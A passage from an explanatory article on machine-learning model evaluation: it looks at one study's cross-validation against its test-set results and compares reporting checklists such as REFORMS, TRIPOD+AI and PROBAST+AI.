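| Logistic regression | 75.82 | 90.26 | 4 | 25 |
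| Support vector machine | 77.62 | 87.01 | 6 | 24 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 61.89 | 78.89 | 8 | 20 |

*(The last column follows from the published sensitivity and specificity.)*

The support vector machine came first in nested cross-validation and sixth on the test set. Gradient boosting classified one more person correctly than logistic regression. Gradient boosting's 26 correct predictions out of 29 are compatible with a true accuracy from 74% to 96%, and this range does not account for its being the best of eight models.

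Selection can't explain the whole gap between the two sets of scores, because all four models that have both scores did 9 to 17 points better on the test set. The 29 people in the test set may have been an unusually easy group. The final models also trained on slightly more people, 115 instead of the 92 in each outer fold.

Simson and colleagues acknowledge that a few predictions could change the results and urge readers to consider the nested scores alongside the test scores. They could have avoided the problem by choosing the support vector machine on its nested score and using the test set only for that model. Their main result would then have been 87.01, with a warning about the 29 people. The paper also omits results for default settings, the search grids, and intervals for any measure except AUC. One chart shows a different top three from the results table, which suggests that the chart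 comes from another run.

### Reporting standards and their effect

Four tools cover parts of this procedure. REFORMS is a checklist of 32 items for any science that uses machine learning. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of 27 main items for medical prediction models and replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates a tool that reviewers use to judge such models. Model info sheets (Kapoor and Narayanan) are forms in which authors argue that their study has no leakage.

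| Tool | Tuning and baselines | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| REFORMS | Details of tuning; reasons why the baselines are appropriate | Splits, selection of the final model, leakage, uncertainty |
| TRIPOD+AI | All model-building steps, including tuning; numbers of patients and events used for tuning | Use of the data, internal validation, performance with intervals |
| PROBAST+AI | Overfitting, as part of a judgement on the analysis | Sample size, validation strategy, missing data, leakage |
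| Model info sheets | Only where they could cause leakage | Separation of training and test data, legitimate columns, a suitable test set |

REFORMS comes closest to covering unequal tuning, since under its guidance authors should explain how they trained and optimised the baselines. TRIPOD+AI covers the measures used to compare models but has no item on whether each model received similar tuning. Collins and colleagues stress that it guides reporting and doesn't prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model, so a team could describe a bad analysis clearly and still comply.

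PROBAST+AI does require a verdict. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, reviewers answer 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it, on a scale from "yes" to "no". *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* lists leakage and overfitting among the topics in PROBAST+AI's analysis section. A sensible combination for a small comparison is REFORMS for the write-up, plus TRIPOD+AI in medicine, and PROBAST+AI as a check before submission.

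The best evidence that checklists change practice comes from code sharing. About half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included code and data in 2018. REFORMS reports that the share rose above 75% in 2019, when the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended including them. The comparison has no control group, so sharing may have been rising anyway. It also doesn't show that the analyses improved.

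The evidence on preventing leakage is weaker. Kapoor and Narayanan argue on Princeton University's project page that info sheets would have exposed the leak in each of the four civil-war papers, although nobody could have found those errors by reading the papers. This is the inventors' judgement after the fact, not a trial with new authors. They add that a reader can verify a sheet only if the analysis is reproducible. REFORMS's developers also call a checklist "far from enough" in AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

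Medical reporting has improved slowly at best. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, a 2021 review of cancer models, concluded that reporting still needed to improve, six years after the first TRIPOD statement. For *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, published in January 2026, the reviewers chose the older version of PROBAST. Many of the studies predated the new version and lacked details on leakage safeguards and tuning, so a full assessment would mainly have recorded missing information. Both the October guide and the multiple sclerosis benchmark still cite the 2015 TRIPOD statement, more than two years after it was replaced. Researchers can now measure compliance with the new checklist using the scoring system in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025).
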